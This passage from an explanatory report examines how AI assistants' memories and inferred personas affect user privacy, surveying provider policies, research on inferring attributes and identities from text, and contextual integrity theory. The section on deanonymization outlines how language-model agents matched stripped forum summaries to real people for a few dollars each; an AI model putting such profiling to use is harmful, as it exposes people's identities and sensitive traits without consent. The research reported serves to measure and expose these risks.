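Entries are also more identifying in combination. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP and whose wife Maria is expecting their second child. Few people match all of these facts, even though many match any one of them. Among 577 users with at least three memories, a model rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk.

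These percentages are estimates based on GPT-5's labels for the entries. Garimella reports spot checks but no rate of agreement with human annotators, and calls the work a first pass, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Nobody tried to identify the users.

### Model training

OpenAI may also use chats and "remembered information" from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. A synthesised profile of a user, including any wrong guesses, could therefore become training material. OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover the persona-based training that Jin and colleagues developed, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI does this. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business accounts.

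In 2025, Anthropic let consumer users choose whether it could train on their chats, and its *Updates to our consumer terms* gave existing users until 8 October to decide. If a user agrees, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years in a form separated from the user's identity. A user who later changes their mind can prevent future use, but the data remain in models that Anthropic has already trained. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the training data exclude incognito chats and raw content from connected services, unless the user copies that content into a conversation.

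### Connected tools and employers

Connected tools can supply information to an assistant's memory and receive information from it. If a user connects Gmail, ChatGPT can draw on emails that other people wrote. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as location or diet, to write a more useful web search. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), search and shopping partners handle the information they receive on their own terms. A restaurant search could therefore reveal to a search partner a medical diet the user mentioned months earlier. Anthropic is stricter about linked financial accounts. Once Claude has used them in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat or search it later.

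Employers can also have access. OpenAI allows administrators of business accounts to see members' content. Anthropic says that the owners of an organisation's account can't view a member's individual memories, but standard data exports include memory entries, so an employer may be able to get them that way.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. It estimates users' ages partly from the topics they discuss. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, its system may use memories and recent chats to choose an ad if the user has ad personalisation and memory turned on. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. A pram seller would therefore not receive Marta's persona, but could still benefit if OpenAI's system used it to select the seller's ad for her.

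OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health or politics. This rule restricts where an ad appears, but doesn't specify whether a remembered health detail could influence an ad under a conversation about flats. Users can turn off personalisation, pay for a plan without ads, or remove ads from the free plan by accepting lower usage limits. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) requires consent for personalised ads. Europeans who refuse may still see ads based on their current chat, location, device and time of day.

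Advertisers may also send information to OpenAI, including what a user has bought from them. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, the policy doesn't specify which categories of purchases this covers. Purchase records, combined with a memory of someone's conversations, could support a much firmer guess about that person. Anthropic has ruled out this use of conversations, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will remain free of ads.

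OpenAI also states in its US policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. As worded, that commitment doesn't cover guesses drawn from ordinary information such as Marta's budget.

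## How accurately can sensitive attributes be inferred from a person's text?

Personas and stored memories can contain guesses about a user, and the harm a guess does depends partly on whether it is right. Since 2023 researchers have measured how often language models guess correctly from a person's text, mostly for facts such as age, sex and location. There is much less evidence on how accurately models guess sensitive attributes such as health, sexuality and politics.

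### What the experiments measure

Attribute inference starts with text that one person wrote and ends with a guess for each attribute on a list. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, describe the task formally. User u has written text tᵤ, and the true values of k attributes are yᵤ₁, …, yᵤₖ. A prompt P combines the text with instructions, and a language model M returns the guesses:

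(ŷᵤ₁, …, ŷᵤₖ) = M(P(tᵤ))

Accuracy is the share of guesses that match the known values across N users:

accuracy = (1/Nk) Σᵤ Σⱼ 1[ŷᵤⱼ = yᵤⱼ]

The last term equals 1 when the guess matches the known value and 0 when it doesn't. Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses M and P to maximize the number of matches. The same formula applies to a provider whose system writes personas, although the provider may have no hostile purpose and usually has more text than an attacker.

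To use the formula, researchers need the true values of the attributes. They can ask the users, rely on what users say about themselves elsewhere, invent the users, or have other people guess the values. They must also decide how close a guess has to be to count as a match. These choices can greatly affect the result.

### How weak clues add up

A short calculation shows how much a system could gain by linking Marta's conversations. Suppose that 4% of users like her are pregnant. This prior probability corresponds to odds of 0.04 to 0.96, or 1 to 24. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among pregnant users than among others. If the clues are independent, the ratios multiply:

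odds after four clues = 1/24 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 are a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. The ratios here are only illustrative.

| Conversation | Likelihood ratio | Probability from this clue alone | Probability from all clues so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick-leave note | 3 | 11% | 11% |
| Anti-nausea medicine | 6 | 20% | 43% |
| Budget with one income fewer | 3 | 11% | 69% |
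| Two-bedroom flats | 2 | 8% | 82% |

The strongest clue alone gives only a 20% chance that Marta is pregnant, so a system that kept the conversations separate would have no good reason to think she was. Even with all four clues, 18 of every 100 users who fit the pattern would not be pregnant.

Independence means that one clue doesn't make another more likely, either among pregnant users or among everyone else. Marta's clues probably don't meet this condition. Someone with migraines might ask for sick leave and need anti-nausea medicine, so the sick-leave note adds less evidence once a system has the medicine question. If the note's ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, the final probability drops from 82% to 69%. People also tend to revise their budget when they look for a new flat, whatever their reason for moving. If the flat search then has a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2, the probability drops further,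 to 57%.

Language models don't normally do this calculation. They produce a guess in words, sometimes with a confidence figure, such as the 78% in the sick-leave example from Monteiro and colleagues. Such a figure may not account for overlapping clues.

### GPT-4 and Reddit users

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first comprehensive test of what general-purpose language models can infer about the author of text supplied to them. Privacy research at the time mostly concerned text that models had memorised during training. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

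"Beyond Memorization" (Staab et al., 2023) ran its main test on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes by hand, then had nine models make up to three guesses per attribute from the comments. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and had at least one right answer among its three guesses 95.2% of the time.

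| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

GPT-4 took between 5 and 20 seconds per profile, compared with a few minutes for a person. One person can also run many copies of the model at once, so Staab and colleagues estimated that profiling with GPT-4 took 1/240 of the time and 1/100 of the money. GPT-4 therefore made it affordable to profile thousands of Reddit users, where a skilled investigator could already have profiled one.

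The 85.5% measures how often the model agreed with human labellers, whose guesses served as the "known" values. The labellers had more information than the model, since they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web. Their labels were fairly reliable, as when Staab and colleagues labelled about a quarter of the data twice, the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222.

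The labels also covered only what a person could tell from the comments. Of 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 users), the test used only the 1,066, or 26%, that labellers were at least "quite certain" about. The comments came from 381 forums that Staab and colleagues had chosen as likely to reveal personal attributes. GPT-4 could therefore usually infer an attribute when a careful person could too, but this doesn't mean it could infer 85% of a typical user's attributes.

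Some of this was also extraction rather than inference. The labellers put 311 of their 1,184 original labels in the easiest category, which includes cases like a doctoral student mentioning their master's degree.

A smaller test doesn't have these problems. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 Twitter users. The organisers of an annual competition had supplied the gender labels. Half the users were men and half were women, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best specialised program had scored 82.2% on another sample from the same competition.

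### Which posts made the inference possible

A correct guess doesn't show which messages revealed the fact. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a profiler that traces each guess to its sources. It stores every post as a separate file, and a model picks out entities, such as jobs and places, and the relationships between them. These form a graph in which each item links back to its post. To infer an attribute, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and the model cites the items that support its guess.

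Khan and colleagues tested the system on two collections, SynthPAI and PANDORA. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues created SynthPAI because ethical and privacy concerns had left researchers without suitable public data. Its comments come from language-model agents on a simulated version of Reddit, as described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. PANDORA contains real Reddit histories, with age and sex labels taken from the short tags that users display beside their names. Khan and colleagues removed comments in which PANDORA users directly disclosed their age or sex, so the PANDORA results depend less on extraction.

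Researchers compared GraphProfiler with two other methods, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for all three. The method from *Beyond Memorization* puts a person's whole history into one request, while AutoProfiler uses agents that work through the history in several steps.

| Method | SynthPAI (eight attributes, 269 invented users) | PANDORA (age and sex, 208 real users) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in one request | 88.7% | 92.1% |
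| AutoProfiler | 88.3% | 57.0% |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7% | 84.6% |

The simplest method was the most accurate on both collections, although it failed for seven PANDORA users whose histories were too long. AutoProfiler scored low on PANDORA mostly because there were 64 users it couldn't complete. The scoring was lenient, because the right country could count as a match for a city, and an age range counted if it included the true age.

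GraphProfiler's main contribution is that it cites the comments that support each guess. It cited a median of 2.6% of a PANDORA user's comments when guessing age and 3.1% when guessing sex, or about a dozen comments for a user with the average of 450. GPT-4o inferred the attribute 51.9% of the time from the cited comments alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments.

In another test, Khan and colleagues chose 30 PANDORA users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited comments and rebuilt the graphs. The success rate fell from 100% to 73.3%. Deleting the same number of random comments reduced it to 88.3%, although some of that drop may be ordinary variation between runs. The cited comments mattered, but most of the guesses stayed correct without them because other comments contained similar clues.

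Marta would have the same problem if she tried to protect herself by deleting her strongest clue, the question about medicine. The other three clues would still give a probability of 43% if they were independent.

### Real ChatGPT histories

Results from Reddit may not apply to conversations with an assistant, because Reddit users write for other people to read, often about themselves, while people use an assistant to fix code, draft letters or plan a budget. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested attribute inference on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also supplied their age, gender and country.

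Meta's Llama 3.3 first removed messages in which users explicitly identified themselves, for example by giving their age. It then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The table compares its accuracy, calculated from the results for each group, with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Always the most common answer |
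|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% (India) |
| Gender | 76% | 66% (male) |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% (25–34) |

The result for country is the most impressive, because the model could name any country in the world. Some users were easy to place, though, such as the many Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese. In their introduction, Zaman and Garimella describe removing named entities such as places, but in their methods section they apply that step only to a separate audit, so local names may have remained.

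For gender, the model did only 10 points better than a program that always answers "male". It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women. It also missed almost half of the Pakistani users and didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

The model gave a short explanation with each guess. Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of these explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and contemporary interests with youth. A model's stated reasons aren't always what produced its answer, but the errors fit these stereotypes. In 113 of the 124 cases where the model named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom.

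Stereotypes also complicate the finding that models need little text. When the model reached a stable, correct answer, it typically needed only the first 5% of a history for gender or country, and 70% for age. But a model that guesses male by default will be right about men from the start, whatever they write. The median for identifying women was 20%.

A provider could probably do better than these figures suggest, because it also has the messages that the researchers removed. Stronger models would probably help too. In a trial on 100 examples per attribute, accuracy on gender rose from 62% with an eight-billion-parameter model to 76% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Zaman and Garimella note that commercial models might be more capable but might also refuse to guess.

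The researchers also tested how well the model inferred some sensitive attributes of 212 of the Indian participants. They scored the model by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. Using ChatGPT histories, the model scored 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of the participants were Hindu, for example, always answering "Hindu" would also score 0.71.

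The same people had also donated their Google and YouTube histories, which allowed a direct comparison. YouTube searches revealed more about religion, with a score of 0.83, while ChatGPT logs revealed more about voting than the other sources. Assistant logs are therefore comparable to search histories as a source of personal information.

### Personality

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, studied 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, to sort users into three classes for each personality trait. It did better than chance in multiple cases, but not all. For extraversion, its accuracy on conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, for example,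 the model would be right 48% of the time.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the highest accuracy in predicting personality was 61%. The model predicted agreeableness and emotional stability more accurately than conscientiousness, and longer chat histories improved its accuracy. The researchers considered the risk to any one person quite small, but warned of large-scale manipulation. Guesses that are wrong about two times in five could still help a propagandist decide which of two messages to send to a million people, even though they are a poor basis for describing any one person.

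These experiments used existing conversations, but an assistant can also ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model opens with a question about one trait and asks a follow-up if the answer is vague. Staab and colleagues had earlier tested a hostile version, in which one copy of GPT-4 chatted with another that played an invented person and was told not to reveal private details. The first copy still inferred age, sex and location correctly 59.2% of the time. Staab and colleagues simulated the users for ethical reasons, so the result doesn't establish how much real people would reveal.

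### Rare attributes and confident errors

Everyone has an age and lives somewhere, so a model inferring these facts only has to select the right value. For an illness or a pregnancy, it must first determine whether the person is ill or pregnant at all, which makes errors much more common when the attribute is rare.

Suppose 1% of users have a certain illness, and a system detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it flags 90 people who have the illness and 495 who don't. The system is 95% accurate overall, but only 15% of the people it flags are ill. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. The probability that Marta is pregnant also depends on the prior. If only 0.5% of users like her were pregnant, her four clues would give a probability of 35% instead of 82%.

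The Reddit and SynthPAI tests cover eight attributes, none of which is a health condition, sexual orientation or political opinion. The high scores on these tests therefore don't show how often a persona would be correct about those attributes.

The tests also encouraged models to guess. Zaman and Garimella's instructions allowed only "male" or "female" and one of four age brackets, with no option to say that the evidence was too weak. GraphProfiler rates the strength of its evidence, but Khan and colleagues didn't use that rating to filter out weak guesses. A system that writes personas could leave out anything uncertain, though it would then omit some correct inferences.

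Correct guesses can expose what someone kept private, but wrong ones can also do harm. If the assistant wrongly inferred that Marta was pregnant, it might give her unsuitable advice. A woman whose technical questions lead a system to treat her as a man may see job advertisements aimed at men. Users can't easily prevent either kind of harm by choosing their words. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged what could be inferred from short texts and did only a little better than chance.

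### From a profile to a name

Enough inferred attributes can also identify someone whose name isn't in the data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no answer in almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

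Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on interviews that an Anthropic system had conducted with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some details redacted. The researchers selected 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of these identifications correct, though they couldn't be certain. These transcripts resemble assistant logs more closely than forum posts do, but scientists who describe published work are unusually easy to identify.

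In a larger experiment, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised the accounts, a search program shortlisted those similar to each profile, and stronger models compared the candidates. With a threshold strict enough that 99% of the reported matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the owners, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique.

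People's accounts were easier to match when they had written more. In a test on Reddit film forums, Lermen and colleagues split each user's activity into two accounts and tried to reunite them. When 90% of the reported matches had to be correct, they reunited the accounts of 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Users who publicly link their accounts may not be careful about what else they reveal, and every person in the matching experiments had a correct match. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of false matches should be similar in other settings, because a cautious system can decline to answer.

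Even so, the results cast doubt on the assurance from WildChat's creators that conversations could not feasibly be traced to individuals. They also mean that separating chats from account names, as Anthropic does with its training data, protects users less when the text contains many personal details. Marta's persona would fit thousands of people, but the ChatGPT memories of the data engineer in Berlin would fit fewer.

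## What does contextual integrity ask about a flow of information?

A correct inference can still breach someone's privacy. If Marta's doctor works out from her symptoms that she is pregnant, the doctor is doing her job. Few people would be as comfortable with an employer who correctly guessed it from her web searches. Contextual integrity is one explanation of the difference. Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in 2004 to explain what people felt was threatened by computers and databases. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets it out in four theses. Each builds on the one before, so a reader can accept the early ones and reject the later ones.

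### Appropriate flow

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is any movement of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum chose the word because alternatives such as "share", "collect" and "disclose" bring in assumptions that the theory needs to make explicit. There is nothing wrong with a flow in itself, since patients could not get treatment if information didn't move.

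According to the second thesis, a flow is appropriate when it follows the informational norms of its social context, or at least doesn't break them. A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, education or the family, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Informational norms are the rules about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. Some are laws and others are unspoken, and they vary between cultures and over time.

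Malkin (2023), in *Contextual Integrity, Explained*, points out that people readily share gossip with their friends, financial details with their accountant and health details with their doctor, but would find it strange if the accountant asked for a list of their medicines. A context is also different from a place, so if someone's doctor is also a relative, the norms for what the doctor hears at a family party differ from those for what the doctor hears as a physician.

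### Five parameters

The third thesis is that a complete norm specifies five things, which Nissenbaum calls parameters:

flow = (subject, sender, recipient, information type, transmission principle)

The subject is the person the information is about. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver so that a bank can obtain her credit report. The applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the contents of the report are the information type, and the signed waiver is the transmission principle.

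When a patient tells her doctor that she feels sick every morning, the flow is (patient, patient, doctor, symptom, in confidence). The table changes one parameter at a time, first in a way most people would probably accept, then in a way that breaks the norm.

| Parameter changed | The norm still holds | The norm breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | She describes her young child's symptom | She describes a neighbour's symptom, out of curiosity |
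| Sender | The nurse who took her history tells the doctor | Her employer phones the doctor to report it |
| Recipient | A specialist reads the form she filled in | A drug company's marketing team reads the form |
| Information type | She lists her medicines | The doctor presses her to say how she voted |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, unless the law requires the doctor to report an infection | The doctor may sell what she says |

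Most of these cases involve the same symptom, so the sensitivity of the information alone can't explain why some flows are acceptable and others aren't. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, which varied the details of imagined flows. People's judgements depended on all five parameters, and a description that omitted one could be interpreted in different ways.

The verdicts in the table are only informed guesses. Malkin stresses that nobody can derive norms from first principles and the most reliable way to identify them is to study what people believe and expect.

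Each later transfer is also a new flow with its own five values. In one of Malkin's examples, a patient tells a nurse her symptoms, the nurse tells the doctor, the doctor enters them into a computer, and a hacker steals and sells them. The last flow isn't appropriate just because the first one was. Nissenbaum applies a similar argument to higher-order data, her term for information derived from other information.

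### Why established norms come first

A flow that departs from an established norm is a prima facie breach, which means it counts as a violation unless further evaluation justifies it. Nissenbaum gives established norms this advantage because she presumes they represent a settled compromise between people with different interests. But she doesn't want to defend them in every case. Many new flows are beneficial, and a theory that ruled them all out could not be used to criticise a bad norm.

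The fourth thesis therefore describes how to judge the norms themselves. The evaluator compares the new flow with the established one in three layers:

1. The interests of the people affected, including who gains, who loses and how power shifts between them.
2. Ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech.
3. The functions, purposes and values of the context.

Malkin applies these layers to a doctor who wants to use new technology, such as AI dictation software, that needs access to patients' data. The technology would make the doctor's work easier, but patients could lose money if the data led insurers to raise their premiums. The technology would be unjust if it produced worse health outcomes for some groups than for others. The third layer concerns healthcare itself, and whether patients would become less willing to seek treatment.

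This last layer sets the theory apart from an ordinary weighing of gains and losses. Employers would gain from knowing which applicants are healthy, and in principle their gains could outweigh the applicants' losses. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear such disclosures may lie to their doctors, keep changing doctors or stay away. That endangers other people's health as well as their own, and so defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can support disclosure against a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor tells public health officials about a dangerous infection.

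Nissenbaum originally expected evaluators to start from an established practice that resembled the new one. By 2019 she thought that many new practices have no reasonable precursor. In those cases, an evaluator can specify the five parameters and go straight to the three layers. Applying the full theory is therefore demanding, and *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) argues that existing work on language models neglects its fundamental tenets.

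### Use as a sixth parameter

Suppose a clinic searches its records for patients with a certain symptom and sends them an advertisement for a private treatment. The patients gave the clinic this information in confidence, and nobody else has received it. All five parameters have the same values as before, but many patients would object.

Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum to formalise the theory, has urged her to add a parameter for how information is used, noting that US privacy rules for health and financial information often refer to use. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can obtain data by taking over the firm that holds it, even when rules restrict or forbid data flows between the two.

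The question matters especially for AI assistants, because one company often holds the data from the start. Marta's question about the anti-nausea medicine goes from her to the provider whether the provider uses it to answer her, write a persona or select an advertisement.

Malkin suggests that the existing parameters can handle such cases if evaluators define the recipient by its role. Smart speaker owners give their recordings to the company as a provider of information. If the company uses the recordings for advertising, it becomes an advertiser, which is a different recipient even though the data haven't moved. Malkin also describes the outcry when people learned that voice assistant companies had contractors listening to some recordings. The companies had felt free to do this with data they already held, and the data technically never left them, but they had to apologise and backtrack.

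Roles work well when a company's activities are clearly distinct, as advertising is from answering questions, but less well when the company can describe almost anything as improving its service. A separate use parameter would make evaluators state the use, but they would still need a way to decide which uses are acceptable. In a 2015 article, Nissenbaum criticises privacy codes that only require companies to specify their purposes and keep to them. A company can specify any purpose it likes, so these codes give little protection unless something else limits the choice. A use parameter would have the same weakness if companies could fill it in themselves, so the permitted uses would have to come from the norms of the context.

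### Secrecy, control and consent

Under contextual integrity, a patient loses no privacy by describing a symptom to her doctor, because the flow is appropriate. She would lose some if privacy meant secrecy. Nissenbaum therefore objects to the common talk of trading privacy for convenience or security, which assumes that any flow of information is a loss of privacy. Defining privacy as secrecy also leaves people unprotected once others can see something. Anyone in a shop can look into a customer's basket, but Nissenbaum argues that ten people each seeing it once is different from one party recording it ten times.

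Some scholars think she goes too far. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a talk by Sophia Wushanley, who argued that privacy often does act as a barrier to information. Her example is a doctor who must decide whether to tell people that a patient may have exposed them to a disease. On Wushanley's view, the patient loses privacy if the doctor tells these people, though the loss may be justified. Under contextual integrity, an appropriate disclosure involves no loss of privacy. Both views can support the same action, but Wushanley's more easily explains why the doctor should disclose as little as possible.

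Nissenbaum also considers it too narrow to define privacy as control over one's own information, and treats control as one transmission principle among many. Citizens can't choose whether to report their income to the tax authorities, but that flow is appropriate. People also object to more than a lack of control. When Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained Facebook users' data, people were angry about who had received it as well as about the lack of consent.

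Most privacy policies are based on notice and consent, in which a company describes what it will do and lets people refuse. Almost any practice is acceptable under this approach if the company follows the procedure. Nissenbaum considers the evidence overwhelming that privacy policies fail to give people the control they promise. Consent still matters in her theory when the norms of a context require it, but clicking "I agree" can't make every flow appropriate.

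### Can the theory give definite answers?

Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, considers what would happen if courts adopted the theory as law. A judge would have to weigh values such as freedom, efficiency, democracy and security, with no ranking among them. The judge would also have to decide which context a case belonged to, which the parties would dispute. Diamantis, a law professor, expects the side with more money and better lawyers, usually a company, to win most of these arguments.

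Diamantis's main example is Google. Nissenbaum has compared searching the web to doing research in a library, where staff keep readers' records confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. Diamantis replies that his local library asked for his driving licence before issuing a card. If Google is like a library, he argues, it could demand identification before every search.

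A defender could answer that a library needs to know who has borrowed its books, while a search engine doesn't lend anything. The third layer of evaluation allows for that distinction, but someone still has to choose the comparison and decide which parts of it matter.

Prégent (2025) argues in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* that such comparisons are invalid in principle. If norms get their authority from the history and purposes of their own context, a library's norms have no authority over web search. Prégent concludes that the theory can assess a technology that severely disrupts a context's norms and values only in retrospect. Nissenbaum's later view that evaluators don't need a precursor avoids this problem, but it makes Diamantis's more serious. Without an established norm to presume in favour of, the verdict depends entirely on the three layers,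 which leave much room for disagreement.

Malkin accepts that these judgements are subjective and that people will contest them. He values the theory as a structured way to think about a flow. That is enough for an engineer or policy analyst who wants to find out what has changed and argue about it openly, but it is less reassuring for a judge who must rule for one side. Even so, Diamantis says that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available, and that rules based on notice and choice have given companies nearly free rein.

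### Do established norms favour the powerful?

Nissenbaum acknowledges the charge that practices often become established because they suit powerful people. She replies that the three-layer evaluation is as likely as any method to expose "the tyranny of convention". In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) raises the harder case of a technology that reinforces an existing injustice without breaking any established norm. There would then be no prima facie breach to prompt an evaluation.

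O'Neill (2023), in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change*, answers him by defending a broader version of the theory that covers values besides privacy. She argues that the presumption should be weaker for recent norms, for norms whose effects people understand well, and where circumstances have changed a lot. Even an ancient tradition can lose its standing if it no longer serves people's ends. Her reply shows that the theory need not protect unjust norms, but she grants that some harmful changes break no norm, and that evaluators may then need ethical arguments from outside the theory.

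Diamantis adds that companies can change the norms. People protest abrupt changes but get used to a series of small ones, and what they come to expect becomes the new norm. Legal mistakes would make this worse. If a court wrongly forbids a practice, the company can try again with a slightly different version, but if the court wrongly allows it, people adapt and the old norm is hard to recover. ChatGPT's memory could follow this course, now that OpenAI's help page has dropped the commitment about sensitive details. If users come to expect an assistant to store facts about their health, evaluators would judge the next change against that expectation.

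People may also appear to accept a norm when they have no alternative. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe interviews with 19 high-school students, most of whom were comfortable with how school software handled their academic data. Using the software was often compulsory, so their comfort may partly have been resignation. At the same symposium, Noah Apthorpe warned of "context gaming", in which organisations make a questionable flow look normal by shaping people's expectations, for instance through misleading design. He recommended also applying data minimisation, the GDPR principle that limits personal data to what a purpose requires. A company that had manipulated people's expectations could then still fail the data minimisation test.

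Diamantis suggests three changes to the theory: prioritising one party's view of the context, such as the data subject's; ranking the values; and prohibiting some practices, such as facial recognition in public spaces, even if people have come to accept them. He doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity. Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin keep more of the theory in a proposal summarised in *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025). They add a minimum standard of human dignity that applies in every context. A flow would be unjust if it pushed any of ten basic capabilities, such as bodily health or affiliation with other people, below a threshold, and a gain in one capability could not make up for the loss of another. Because this minimum would not depend on users' expectations, companies could not gradually erode it. But it would apply only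 to serious harms, and evaluators would still have to judge most flows by the norms of their context.

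## Can an inference violate privacy when every fact behind it was freely given?

Marta typed every fact behind her persona herself, and nobody tricked her or broke into her account. If a system infers from those facts that she is probably pregnant, it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her. Philosophers disagree about such cases, although most of their examples involve neighbours, doctors and company databases rather than AI assistants.

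### The case that it cannot

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends what he calls the Inference Principle, according to which anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In his main example, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends pictures. Tom is a doctor, and he reasons as follows:

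- (α) Smith is on dialysis.
- (β) Anyone on dialysis has dysfunctional kidneys.
- (γ) Smith has dysfunctional kidneys.

Smith chose to tell Tom α, and Tom read β in a textbook. Smith doesn't know β and may not want Tom to know γ. Even so, Mainz thinks Tom has violated no right, and most readers would probably agree.

A second example is closer to a persona because a machine makes the inference, which is only probable. Jones often bores his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, with details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. His computer infers that Jones probably does too. Mainz again finds no violation, even though Jones wanted to keep his vote private and didn't know that his truck revealed it.

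He gives two main arguments. One is based on the political philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps, however unequal the result. Similarly, if Tom acquired α and β properly and reasoned correctly, it is hard to see at what step he could have wronged anyone.

The other argument is that thoughts alone violate no rights. A racist thought may lead someone to discriminate in a way that may violate a right, but on the usual view the thought itself doesn't. Mainz cites Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote in 1975 that you can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not "by simply knowing something about him".

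Mainz limits his principle to correct inferences from legitimately obtained information. He accepts that an inference can leave someone with less privacy in a purely descriptive sense, and that a company may use an inference wrongly, for example to manipulate voters.

That last limit matters for assistants. Suppose Tom had asked about the dialysis, knowing what he could infer from the answer and that Smith didn't see the connection and would rather Tom not find out. Mainz suggests that Tom would then have obtained the information by deception. A provider is in a similar position if it invites people to bring their problems to an assistant while knowing that its system will derive facts they can't foresee and may want to hide. The provider could answer that it described its practices in a privacy policy, but that works only if users understood the policy. It could also answer that it wanted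 the messages only so that the assistant could reply, but then it has no obvious reason to write a persona.

### Can someone waive a right by accident?

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that people can keep a right to privacy over information that others infer from what they disclose. Waiving a right releases other people from a duty, and they argue that nobody can do this unintentionally. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in her car still owns the car. Someone who unknowingly reveals a fact likewise keeps her right to privacy over it, if she would not have revealed it knowingly.

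Rumbold and Wilson give the example of Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder private. To encourage people to donate DNA for research, she posts her own genetic code online under her name. Brian, a researcher, recognises the disorder in the code and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he violates her right to privacy, even though she published all the data he used.

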